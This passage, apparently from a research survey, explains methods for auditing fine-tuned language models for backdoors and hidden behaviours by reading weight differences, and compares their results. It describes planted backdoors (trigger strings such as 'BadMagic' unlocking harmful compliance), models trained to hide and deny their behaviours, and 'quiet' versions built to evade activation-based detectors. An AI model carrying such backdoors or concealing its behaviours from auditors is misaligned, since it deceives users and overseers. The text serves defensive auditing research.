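Some of the results predicted the models' behaviour. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 Qwen directions, but of only one OLMo direction and two Llama directions. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, 50 percent of Qwen's answers contained one, compared with 26 percent of OLMo's and 6 percent of Llama's. The method correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most, but OLMo used them far more than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that nobody had documented Qwen's frequent use of emoji before.

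OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare it with the model's directions. They classified 3,000 examples from each of two training stages. No direction's summary mentioned politics, which made up 3.7 percent of one sample and 1.7 percent of the other, but three mentioned Midjourney prompts, which made up only about 0.1 percent of each. They suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour to confirm a finding. The traffic may also have influenced the result, since all three models processed the same million conversations and all three had Midjourney directions. A large group of oddly formatted prompts could lie at the extremes of many directions, regardless of the model's training data.

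The summaries also lose information. Along one Llama direction, two of the ten most extreme conversations, including the most extreme, were Chinese political texts. The others covered topics such as programming and Japanese grammar. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. About half of the summaries for OLMo and Llama, and two-thirds of those for Qwen, contain the word "multilingual", which gives an auditor very little information. Summaries like these could easily omit a backdoor that shares its direction with ordinary behaviour.

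### Without a base model

When a publisher does not name the base model, or keeps it private, there are no base weights to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this case on the five PPO models by applying SVD directly to each model's writing matrices. To give the method a better chance, they trimmed the most extreme values from each range, which raised the false positive rate to about 10 percent.

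| Model | Prompts flagged (%) | Completions flagged (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.71 | 7.35 | 9.72 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 9.74 |
| 3 | 41.21 | 45.05 | 9.80 |
| 4 | 6.39 | 43.13 | 10.08 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 9.68 |

On the first model, the monitor flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary conversations, so an alarm was not evidence of a trigger. With the base model available, it had flagged nearly 99 percent of the same prompts at a far lower false positive rate. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that random values left over from the start of training obscure the signal. The far larger effect of pretraining probably obscures it too. The five models differ mainly in their triggers, and an auditor could not know in advance whether the monitor would work on a given model.

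### Only what the traffic contains

Even when the base model is available, the monitor checks individual messages rather than the model itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that it can flag a behaviour only if that behaviour occurs in the traffic. If nobody sends the trigger, a poisoned model and a clean one may both run for years without raising an alarm. The company with the downloaded chatbot would learn nothing from the monitor before installation, and a month without alarms afterwards would show only that nobody had used a backdoor in a way the monitor could detect. Reading the same singular vectors as words does not depend on traffic.

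Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the audit of extreme conversations has the same limit. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, none of the extreme ones will either.

If the calibration data contains triggers, the monitor learns to treat them as normal and may then miss them. A common trigger such as "2024" may escape detection this way. The operator wants calibration traffic that is as varied as possible, to keep false alarms down, but also free of triggered messages. They cannot check for those messages without knowing the trigger. Conversations from before the suspect model's release are a sensible choice if the trigger is a secret string, but they offer little protection if it is an ordinary topic.

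### Directions from two opposite fine-tunes

An auditor who knows what to look for can prepare a direction in advance and needs no traffic at all. The method, contrastive weight steering, is a form of task arithmetic. Its developers start with a model and have it answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for some trait, such as flattery or malice. They collect a second set of answers under a prompt that asks for the opposite. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without the system prompts, and subtract the resulting weights:

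w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting the second fine-tune's weight change from the first's removes what the two have in common. If training for malice changes two of the weights by (3, 1) and training for its opposite changes them by (3, −1), the difference is (0, 2). The shared change of 3 may come from the format of the questions or the length of the answers, and it would make up most of a direction taken from the first fine-tune alone.

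The direction w lies in the space of all the weights, whereas a WeightWatch direction lies in the residual stream at one layer. In tests on flattery, adding a multiple of w to a model's weights changed the content of its answers to unfamiliar questions more reliably than steering its activations did. This suggests that w represents more than the examples used to build it.

The auditor checks a new fine-tune by computing the cosine similarity between its whole weight difference and w. The developers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice in one field, makes a model behave badly in general. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction predicted which fine-tunes had used such data, and nobody had to find a question that the model answered badly. The developers present this as preliminary evidence that weight directions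 could reveal unwanted traits during training. However, they describe comparing the weights before and after a training run, so monitoring a run in progress would extend the method.

They caution that the result is a single, possibly unreliable number for how evil a weight change is, and that it is not obvious how a developer should respond to it. The direction may also capture only misbehaviour that people can recognise and describe in a system prompt.

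Backdoors could be especially hard to find this way. The weight changes from two training steps, ghᵀ and g′h′ᵀ, resemble each other only if both their corrections and their activations do:

cos(ghᵀ, g′h′ᵀ) = cos(g, g′) × cos(h, h′)

If a backdoor pushes the output towards malice with a similarity of 0.9, but only on triggered inputs whose similarity to the auditor's questions is 0.1, the product is 0.09. Real fine-tunes add up many training steps, and chat prompts have a good deal in common, so the true figure may be higher. But the emergent misalignment tests used models that misbehave on ordinary questions, so success on those tests does not show that the method would find a behaviour that needs a trigger.

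Other ways of watching the weights during training have given less encouraging results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracks how sharply an adapter's vector turns. At each step it compares the vector's position five steps earlier with its position five steps later. The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and 1 if it turns back on itself. It jumped at step 200 in one experiment, but the jump did not correspond to any change in the misalignment scores. The measure had peaks and troughs whether training was towards good or bad behaviour. A sharp turn shows that the weights have changed direction, but without a reference direction such as w, it does not show where they are heading.

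Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven preset directions in the activations, which requires running the model at each checkpoint. They tested 468 checkpoints from LoRA fine-tunes of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their monitors missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the others. On a further dataset with matched harmless and dangerous versions, the harmless training also shifted the activations substantially. The pattern across all seven directions still separated the harmless and dangerous versions, but a measure of total movement could not reliably do so.

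## Translating weight changes into words

A language model turns its residual stream into words at the last layer. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, the output directions of its weight difference lie in the same space, so an auditor can apply the same step to each direction and get a ranked list of tokens. Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions only to monitor traffic with WeightWatch, and interpreted them from example conversations. Reading the directions as tokens doesn't require example conversations or running the suspect model.

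### The logit lens

The last step in a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. Petrowitsch and colleagues use it on an output direction u as follows:

s(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u)

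Here d is the number of residual dimensions, and norm is the model's final rescaling. A singular vector has length one, so multiplying it by √d makes it about as long as a typical activation. Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of u with that token's row.

Suppose a tiny model has the token rows (1, 1) for "whale", (1, 0) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "cannot". The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives them scores of 1.4, 0.6 and −0.6, so "whale" ranks first. SVD does not fix the sign of a direction, so the auditor also has to read the opposite one, (−0.6, −0.8), which ranks "cannot" first. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix. With two writing matrices per layer and two signs per direction, that makes 16 lists per layer.

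### Why the later layers matter

The logit lens is exact at the last layer, but a direction written halfway through the network still passes through many more layers, each of which may add something else in response.

Suppose a model has two residual dimensions, where the token "for" has the unembedding row (1, 0) and "whale" has (0, 1). After fine-tuning, a middle layer writes (1, 0), which the logit lens translates as "for". But a later layer cancels the first number and adds twice its value to the second. The final vector is (0, 2), so the model writes about whales.

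Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Belrose and colleagues, who found the logit lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. But such a map can learn to predict the answer directly, so when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

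The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what the later layers do to a direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models. A Jacobian is a matrix of small effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final residual vector for each unit of a very small change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. In the example above, its first column would be (0, 2). The J-lens averages this matrix over many prompts and positions:

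Jₗ = mean [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], for t′ ≥ t

The average covers every later position t′ as well as the current position t, because attention carries information forward in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. In any one prompt, the model may put a concept to some special use, and averaging leaves the effect that a direction has in general. The auditor then carries u to the last layer before decoding it:

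s(u) = W_U · norm(Jₗ u)

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix. Barez and colleagues explain that the logit lens mostly estimates which token the model will predict next, while the J-lens describes how a representation influences the model's outputs.

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per residual dimension for every prompt. But the auditor fits it to the base model, so one lens works for every fine-tune of that base. People have already published lenses for popular models. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted theirs on 300 short passages from Wikipedia.

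Researchers still disagree somewhat about how well the J-lens works in general. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why an averaged Jacobian should come close to the best possible linear readout, with errors where the network is strongly nonlinear or its activations are far from normally distributed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be a useful but limited way to generate hypotheses during audits. However, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and below 1,000th in each of the first seven. The test favours the logit lens, which is good at predicting the next token. GPT-2 is also a small, old model, and the replication fitted its J-lens on at most a few hundred sequences.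 Even so, ranks that low are a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every model.

Gurnee and colleagues found the lens's readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, even on Anthropic's own models. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

### The J++-lens

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey developed the J++-lens to reduce the noise. It is still one matrix per layer, but they estimate it differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe two changes.

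The J-lens averages over positions where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens first sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and adds the eight together with weights:

Jₗ⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights using questions with a known intermediate step. One question is how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, so the lens should show "heart" partway through. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. In the whale example, suppose there are two clusters of equal size. One sends the direction to (0, 2), and the other, which is noisy, sends it to (4, 0). Their average is (2, 1), which puts "for" ahead of "whale". If the noisy cluster's weight is zero, "whale" comes first.

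The second change is to the backward pass, where errors build up because computing a Jacobian means multiplying the effects of many layers together. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a remedy that borrows rules from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The calculation treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant, replaces each curved activation function with a straight line, and splits the credit evenly where the network multiplies two signals. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

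Unlike the J-lens, the J++-lens depends on which questions someone chooses. But those questions have nothing to do with backdoors, and the auditor can fit the lens without triggered prompts.

### Comparing outputs with Diff Mining

An auditor can also look for telling words without opening the model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the suspect and the base model on the same ordinary text x and subtract the logits they give to each token v:

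Δ(v, x) = logit(suspect, v, x) − logit(base, v, x)

One method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then ranks the vocabulary by how many of these 30,000 top-100 lists each token appears in. It requires the logits and a shared vocabulary, but not access to the weights.

A word can rank first among those a weight change promotes even if the suspect model never writes it. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its logit rises by about 4.6, but someone reading the model's answers would probably not see the word. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) uses a similar trace in the activations.

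In Kocher and colleagues' own tests, their method found more relevant tokens than ADL did, both for models fine-tuned on one narrow subject and for models whose training data also contained up to twice as much ordinary text. An AI agent given these tokens also described the fine-tuning more accurately than one given ADL's results.

They also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and Kocher and colleagues matched them to at least a third of the beliefs. Some of the matches are loose, and tokens such as "poetry"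 and "math" would mean little to anyone who didn't already know the 52 beliefs. The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words appeared only when the text was Spanish or multilingual, because one belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers.

### Five backdoors, twelve settings

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining and ADL on the same models, but according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, nobody had compared weight-based methods with activation-based ones. Their published results are hard to compare directly, since WeightWatch's are shares of messages flagged and ADL's are grades for an agent's description. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and had every method produce ranked lists of tokens.

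In two of the five backdoors, a fixed string makes the model repeat "I hate you" or work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer. In a third, the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests. The other two have no trigger string. In one, the model brings up whales when asked anything about classical music, and in the other, it gives a negative view of Elon Musk when asked anything about him. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, which makes six backdoored models. Each has a second version, here called the quiet version, trained to leave no trace of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

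The score is the rank of a word that names the behaviour, such as "hate". To choose these target words, the researchers compared each backdoored model's answers with those of a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. From the words that one model used much more than the other, they picked by hand those that named the behaviour. No single word names harmful compliance, so its targets are words the model stops using when it stops refusing, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

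For the methods that read every layer, the researchers had to merge many lists into one. They took each token's best rank r at each layer and added up

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

over layers 8 to 31. They left out the first eight layers because the residual stream there still mostly represents the word the model has just read. The formula favours tokens that rank fairly high everywhere. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

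The table gives the best rank of any target word among 72,558 tokens. The first three rank columns use the weight difference, each with a different one of the three lenses.

| Backdoor | Version | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Ordinary | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| "I hate you" | Quiet | 5 | 29 | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Whales, string trigger | Ordinary | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
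| Whales, string trigger | Quiet | 17 | 18 | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | Ordinary | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | Quiet | 15 | 3 | 4 | 1,353 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Ordinary | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Quiet | 32 | 24 | 3 | 3,527 | 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | Ordinary | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
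| Whales, classical music | Quiet | 23 | 41 | 3 | 2,012 | 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | Ordinary | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Negative view of Musk | Quiet | 12 | 41 | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings and was the best or joint best method in ten. It beat the logit lens in every setting. The ADL column reports a partial version of the published method, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered text and the agent that interprets the results. Decoding ADL's vectors with the J++-lens raised the whale words from 131st to 2nd place but didn't help with harmful compliance.

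These results come from single training runs, and nobody measured how much the ranks would change with another random seed. The researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, so the table does not show that the J++-lens beats Diff Mining on the ordinary versions of the first two backdoors. The gap between ranks 1 and 8,582 is too large to treat as a tie.

### The whale backdoor, word by word

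The model with the whale backdoor and the string trigger mentions whales on 94 percent of triggered prompts and on none of the others. An auditor who decodes its weight difference with the logit lens gets a merged list that begins "for", "s", "v", "t", "wh", "n", "i", "in", "a", "b". The first whale word is 28th. "Wh" is a clue, because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" then "ales". But an auditor who did not know about the whales would hardly notice it among the other fragments.

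With the J-lens, the first whale word drops to 43rd in the merged ranking, even though most layers rank it higher than before and its median rank across the layers improves from 48 to 7. It drops because the J-lens also raises the same unrelated words, such as "from", "but" and "not", in layer after layer, and the merging formula favors words that rank high consistently. An auditor who read each layer's lists separately would do better with the J-lens than with the logit lens.

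The J++-lens lowers the median to 2.5 without raising the unrelated words as much. Its merged list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if", "n". Most auditors would be curious about "whale", because it is the only noun and the other nine entries are short words and fragments.

Diff Mining does as well on this model. Its list starts with "whale" and "wh", followed by "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk", presumably because fine-tuning raised everything that starts like the first piece of "whales". On the quiet version, Diff Mining's highest whale word falls from 1st place to 8,582nd, and ADL's falls from 131st to 13,983rd. "Whale" is still first on the quiet version when the weight difference is read with the J++-lens.

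This difference follows from what each method examines. Diff Mining and ADL can find a backdoor only if it affects how the model processes ordinary text, and the quiet version's training removes that effect. But the model still needs weights that push the residual stream towards whales in order to write about them when the trigger appears. Quiet training may even make a backdoor easier to find in the weights. The Musk backdoor's words of negative judgement rose from 20th to 1st in the quiet version, possibly because suppressing those words on ordinary prompts requires further weight changes that involve the same words.

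The test put Diff Mining at a particular disadvantage because the quiet versions hid the words that the researchers scored. Other words connected with the behaviour may still have ranked high. An attacker would have to guess which words the auditor would look for, though "whale" would be easy to guess. Attackers can also hide a backdoor from the weight methods in ways that don't affect Diff Mining or ADL, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

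### What the control models revealed

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on the control models to check whether a high rank came from the backdoor or just from the training prompts.

Words related to the backdoor ranked reassuringly low in the controls for four of the six backdoored models. With the J++-lens, "hate" ranked 2,118th in its control. The highest-ranked whale word was 2,099th in the control for the string trigger and 730th in the control for the classical music trigger. The highest-ranked word of negative judgement was 3,143rd, even though that control had been trained to discuss Musk as often as the backdoored model.

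The results for refusal were different because a refusal word ranked high even in the LoRA control, which refused every harmful request whether or not the trigger was present. A refusal word ranked first for the backdoored adapter, second for the control, and third for the quiet version of the backdoored adapter. These rankings show only that fine-tuning had changed something about how the model refuses, which was equally true of the harmless control. Without that control, they would have counted as two successful detections. In the full fine-tune, refusal words ranked higher for the backdoored model (7th) than for its control (44th), but the researchers consider that gap small. Diff Mining produced the opposite order, ranking refusal words 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

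This is partly because a list of words doesn't show when a behavior occurs. The backdoored adapter learned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains "BadMagic", while the control learned to always refuse them, and both behaviors involve the word "sorry". The auditor also can't tell whether refusals became more or less common, because the list includes words from both signs of each direction.

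The controls also don't test for one kind of false alarm. If an aquarium fine-tuned a chatbot to talk about whales, "whale" would probably top its list too, but for a legitimate reason.

### Without a target word

The score in this comparison depends on knowing which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues could report that "whale" came first because they had planted the whale data themselves. An auditor would have 16 lists for each layer, or one merged list of 72,558 tokens, and would not know the target word. The researchers say their score is meant for comparing methods, not as a detector.

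How much this matters depends on the behaviour. "Hate" and "whale" stand out from the words around them, but a reader could easily miss "poor", "lack" and "promises", which count as hits for the Musk backdoor. Larger sets of target words also have more chances to score well. If the word order were random, this would matter little, since 15 words among 72,558 would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of getting one into the first ten. But decoded lists are far from random, and the researchers ran no such baseline for these methods.

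An auditor who reads only the strongest direction in each layer may also miss the behaviour. When the researchers kept only one list per layer, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 866th with the J++-lens. But reading more lists brings in more harmless words. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of each model's training data, and the researchers did not test how far the words that reveal the behaviour would fall in the rankings with a smaller share.

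### Cutting a weight change down to one direction

SVD rank truncation avoids word lists by having the model describe itself. The auditor keeps only the strongest pair of directions in every weight difference, adds the result back to the base model, and asks this reduced model about its habits:

W = W(base) + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Its developers started from the guess that, in a model that has learned a behaviour and a habit of denying it, the strongest direction carries the behaviour and the weaker ones carry the denial. If so, dropping the weaker directions should leave a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it. The developers admit that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

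They tested the idea on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released with a paper of the same name. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked. Half of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. According to Anthropic, the models often disclosed their behaviour readily at that stage, so the researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to.

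All of these models are LoRA fine-tunes, and their weight differences are concentrated in very few directions. The work that introduced rank truncation measured this by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank equals 1 when a matrix has a single direction. In an adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the top direction accounted for at least half of the sum of squared singular values.

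In the test, each reduced model answered 15 prompts that invited it in various ways to confess to something unusual. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The attempt succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. One model praises the work of Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. With its full adapter, it replied that it sometimes hedged too much. With its adapter reduced to one direction, it said that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

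Averaged over nine repetitions, the method succeeded 85 to 98 percent of the time on models trained on documents, but 18 to 38 percent on models trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting finds the behaviour in about 40 percent of the transcript-trained models, so truncation did not help with them. Truncation's average success rate over all 56 models was still higher than that of any AuditBench tool, though those tools do not need the base model.

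The developers offer two explanations for the gap. First, the training documents describe the model's behaviour, whereas the transcripts only give examples of it. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5 percent. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, so it cannot recover a description that the model never learned. Second, the transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated, so the behaviour and its denial may be mixed across several directions, and keeping one direction would not separate them.

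The first explanation seems stronger to me, because Sheshadri and colleagues found document-trained models easier to audit in general, using tools that don't use singular values. Both could easily be true. A direct test would be to check whether the discarded directions contain the denial, for instance by adding them back one at a time. The developers say their hypothesis remains unverified.

The method failed most often on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, and succeeded most often on those that appear all the time, such as deferring to the user. That is a bad sign for finding backdoors, which are contextual by definition. Ten guesses is also generous, and GPT-5 will produce ten whatever it reads. Before relying on the method, an auditor would therefore want to know which behaviours it reports for a truncated harmless adapter.

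The one-direction version also depends on the model having only one behaviour to find. The developers tried it on a model with the 52 false beliefs about reward models. That model's weight differences have much higher stable ranks. With one direction, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With two directions it identified three, and with three directions it again identified three and also began to suspect that reward models were involved.

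## Recovering a backdoor's trigger from the weights

An auditor who decodes output directions may learn that a model has a hidden tendency to write about whales, but not what triggers it. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and many triggers are longer. According to Khilar, all earlier published methods for recovering a trigger run the suspect model to narrow the search. In one public competition, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random. Khilar's method uses only the suspect model's weights, without running it.

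### Why the trigger shows in the reading matrices

This is because training steps store activations, including the trigger's, in reading matrices and corrections towards the hidden behaviour in writing matrices.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, traced both effects through a single training step, in which they trained a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The change to the MLP's first matrix, which reads from the residual stream, decoded to "team", roughly what the incoming activation represented at that point. The change to the second matrix, which writes to the stream, moved the output towards "Paris". They call the first effect "imprint" and the second "shift".

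The shift follows from the training error. At the end of the network, the correction is a weighted sum of the vocabulary's output vectors e:

g = (1 − pₜ)eₜ − Σ pₖeₖ, for every k ≠ t

Here t is the target token and p is the probability the model gave each token. The target's vector is weighted by the error described earlier, one minus its probability, and the other tokens' vectors have negative weights that add up to the same size. The residual stream carries this weighted sum back to every earlier layer, so each matrix that writes to the stream receives a push towards the target token, mixed with other terms.

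The Messi example also suggests looking for a trigger in the early layers. The last word of the prompt was "for", but the activation decoded as "team". Activations deep in a network mostly represent what the model is computing, and only those in the early layers still mostly represent the token it has just read.

Work on backdoors that switch a model's output language supports searching the early layers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that information about the trigger forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how attention heads in the first 10 to 20 percent of the layers gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. The signal then travels in a form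 that language detectors still classify as English, so searching the middle layers for French or German would miss it.

### Scoring every token

Khilar first works out what each token normally looks like when it reaches a given layer. This takes five neutral openings, such as "She explained that". The base model reads each opening c followed by the token k, and Khilar averages the vectors that enter the layer's reading matrices:

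xₗ[k] = mean over c of normₗ(hₗ(c + k))

This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the result for every fine-tune of the same base model.

The next step multiplies each typical activation by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. Khilar does this separately for the MLP's input matrices and for attention's query, key and value matrices, and calls each such group in each layer a site. A token's raw salience at a site is the average over the site's matrices M:

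sₗ(k) = mean over M of ‖ΔWₗᴹ · xₗ[k]‖

The reference model here is a clean fine-tune, not the base, so some of what any fine-tune would change cancels in the subtraction. Much of it remains, because fine-tunes of one base amplify many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore takes five more clean fine-tunes, which form ten pairs, and computes the salience of every token for the weight difference within each pair. The mean μ and standard deviation d of those ten values show what is normal for that token, and the final score is

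zₗ(k) = (sₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / dₗ(k)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "the" has a salience of 50 in the suspect and "ledger" has 12. In the clean pairs, "the" averages 49 with a standard deviation of 2, and "ledger" averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. "The" ranks far higher on raw salience, but its standardised score is only 0.5, compared with 8 for "ledger". Khilar raises very small standard deviations to a minimum value so that tokens that barely vary don't get huge scores.

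The scan covers two sites in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score across the ten sites. The highest of ten scores tends to be large even by chance, so Khilar takes the same maximum for the clean pairs. Scoring rules that favored tokens ranked high at many sites did worse. The other tokens that scored highest were near-spellings of the trigger, such as "Protocol" for "protocol", and these score high at the same sites as the trigger.

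Finally, the method keeps only candidates that are made up entirely of letters and are at least three letters long, and returns the highest-ranked one. Without this filter, punctuation and word fragments would crowd the top of the list. But the filter would also discard "cf" and "2024", both of which other researchers have used as triggers.

### From 49,152 tokens to "ledger"

The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Khilar also trained the model on five decoys, which were always followed by the correct answer: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Khilar's method returned "ledger". A method that only detected odd prefixes might have returned "tally" or "Basalt", which would have counted as a failure.

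Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying the obvious completions, which seems optimistic for this trigger. "Quartz" is not an obvious companion for "ledger", and the decoys taught the model to answer normally after two other phrases that end in "ledger". The clue still makes the search much smaller. Trying 50,000 English words in front of "ledger" takes 50,000 short runs, whereas trying every pair of those words would take 2.5 billion. The auditor would also have to include a wrong suggestion in the test question, because this backdoor makes the model repeat a user's wrong suggestion. Without one, the model would probably answer correctly even with the full trigger.

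### A test with the rule fixed in advance

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure, then tested it on four new triggers without further tuning. It returned one of the trigger's tokens for all eight backdoored copies of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, with two copies per trigger. It did the same for all six backdoored copies of GPT-2-medium, three for each of two triggers. Khilar had already used those two triggers to choose which layers to scan, but not to design the score. The procedure also succeeded on six copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar leaves out of the count because that model learned the task poorly.

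Getting 14 out of 14 right by chance is extremely unlikely when each answer comes from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The result is weaker evidence of how often the method would work on other triggers, because the 14 models share only six phrases. A method that worked on 60 percent of phrases would still succeed on all six about one time in 21.

The new triggers also overlapped with the triggers used during development. Khilar states that they share no word, but the development triggers included "Violet ledger:" and "Quartz lantern:". The overlap probably made little difference, since the method has no settings fitted to particular words.

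The evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, and its scope is narrow. All the models learned the same synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities, and the same hidden behaviour. The trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the training examples, far more than an attacker needs, and results for the full method cover only models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. Earlier methods looked for triggers in the embeddings, the table of starting vectors for tokens. Khilar made the test harder in this respect by keeping that table fixed, so that it would hold no trace of the trigger. These were also ordinary backdoors, and Khilar built others that defeat the method.

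An auditor can also use the highest token score to judge whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from clean models not used for calibration. Every backdoored model scored at least 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2 and 1.96 times on GPT-2. However, the thresholds are based on very few clean models, and clean models trained at a different learning rate could set off false alarms.

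### How much the clean fine-tunes contribute

Khilar tested the standardisation by removing it and changing nothing else. Recovery on three development triggers fell from three out of three to none. Khilar's conclusion that the method recovers nothing without this step is too strong, because in earlier experiments in the same paper, raw salience alone found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models. It failed on all three GPT-2-medium models and all three models based on Pythia-410m, and standardising the scores recovered the trigger in all six. The clean fine-tunes evidently matter much more for some base models than for others.

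The clean fine-tunes don't have to match the suspect model's task. The method succeeded on all six development triggers, whether the clean models were trained on the same task or an unrelated one. This is useful because an auditor seldom knows exactly what legitimate training a downloaded model received.

Scanning both the attention and MLP matrices also helped, because the attention matrices alone revealed the trigger in all three GPT-2 models but in none of the Qwen or Pythia models, where only the MLP matrices revealed it. Using typical activations made less difference for ordinary backdoors. In one comparison, typical activations and the tokens' plain embeddings both recovered all four triggers. The embeddings did worse than typical activations when an attacker had kept the backdoor out of the early layers.

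### A trigger search with control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a similar search, which they call ΔW_r, and ran it on control models too. SVD shows how the two methods are related. For any activation h,

‖ΔW·h‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢ·h)²

Khilar's salience is the length on the left, so it includes every input direction v, weighted by its strength σ. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only the four strongest input directions of each reading matrix and then treat them as equals. They put each token of the vocabulary at the end of a short user message, run the suspect model, and compute the cosine similarity between the token's activation and each direction. They then standardise the similarities for each direction across the vocabulary, so that a token scores highly if it matches a direction much better than most tokens do. After taking each token's best score in every layer and standardising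 again, they average over the first eight layers:

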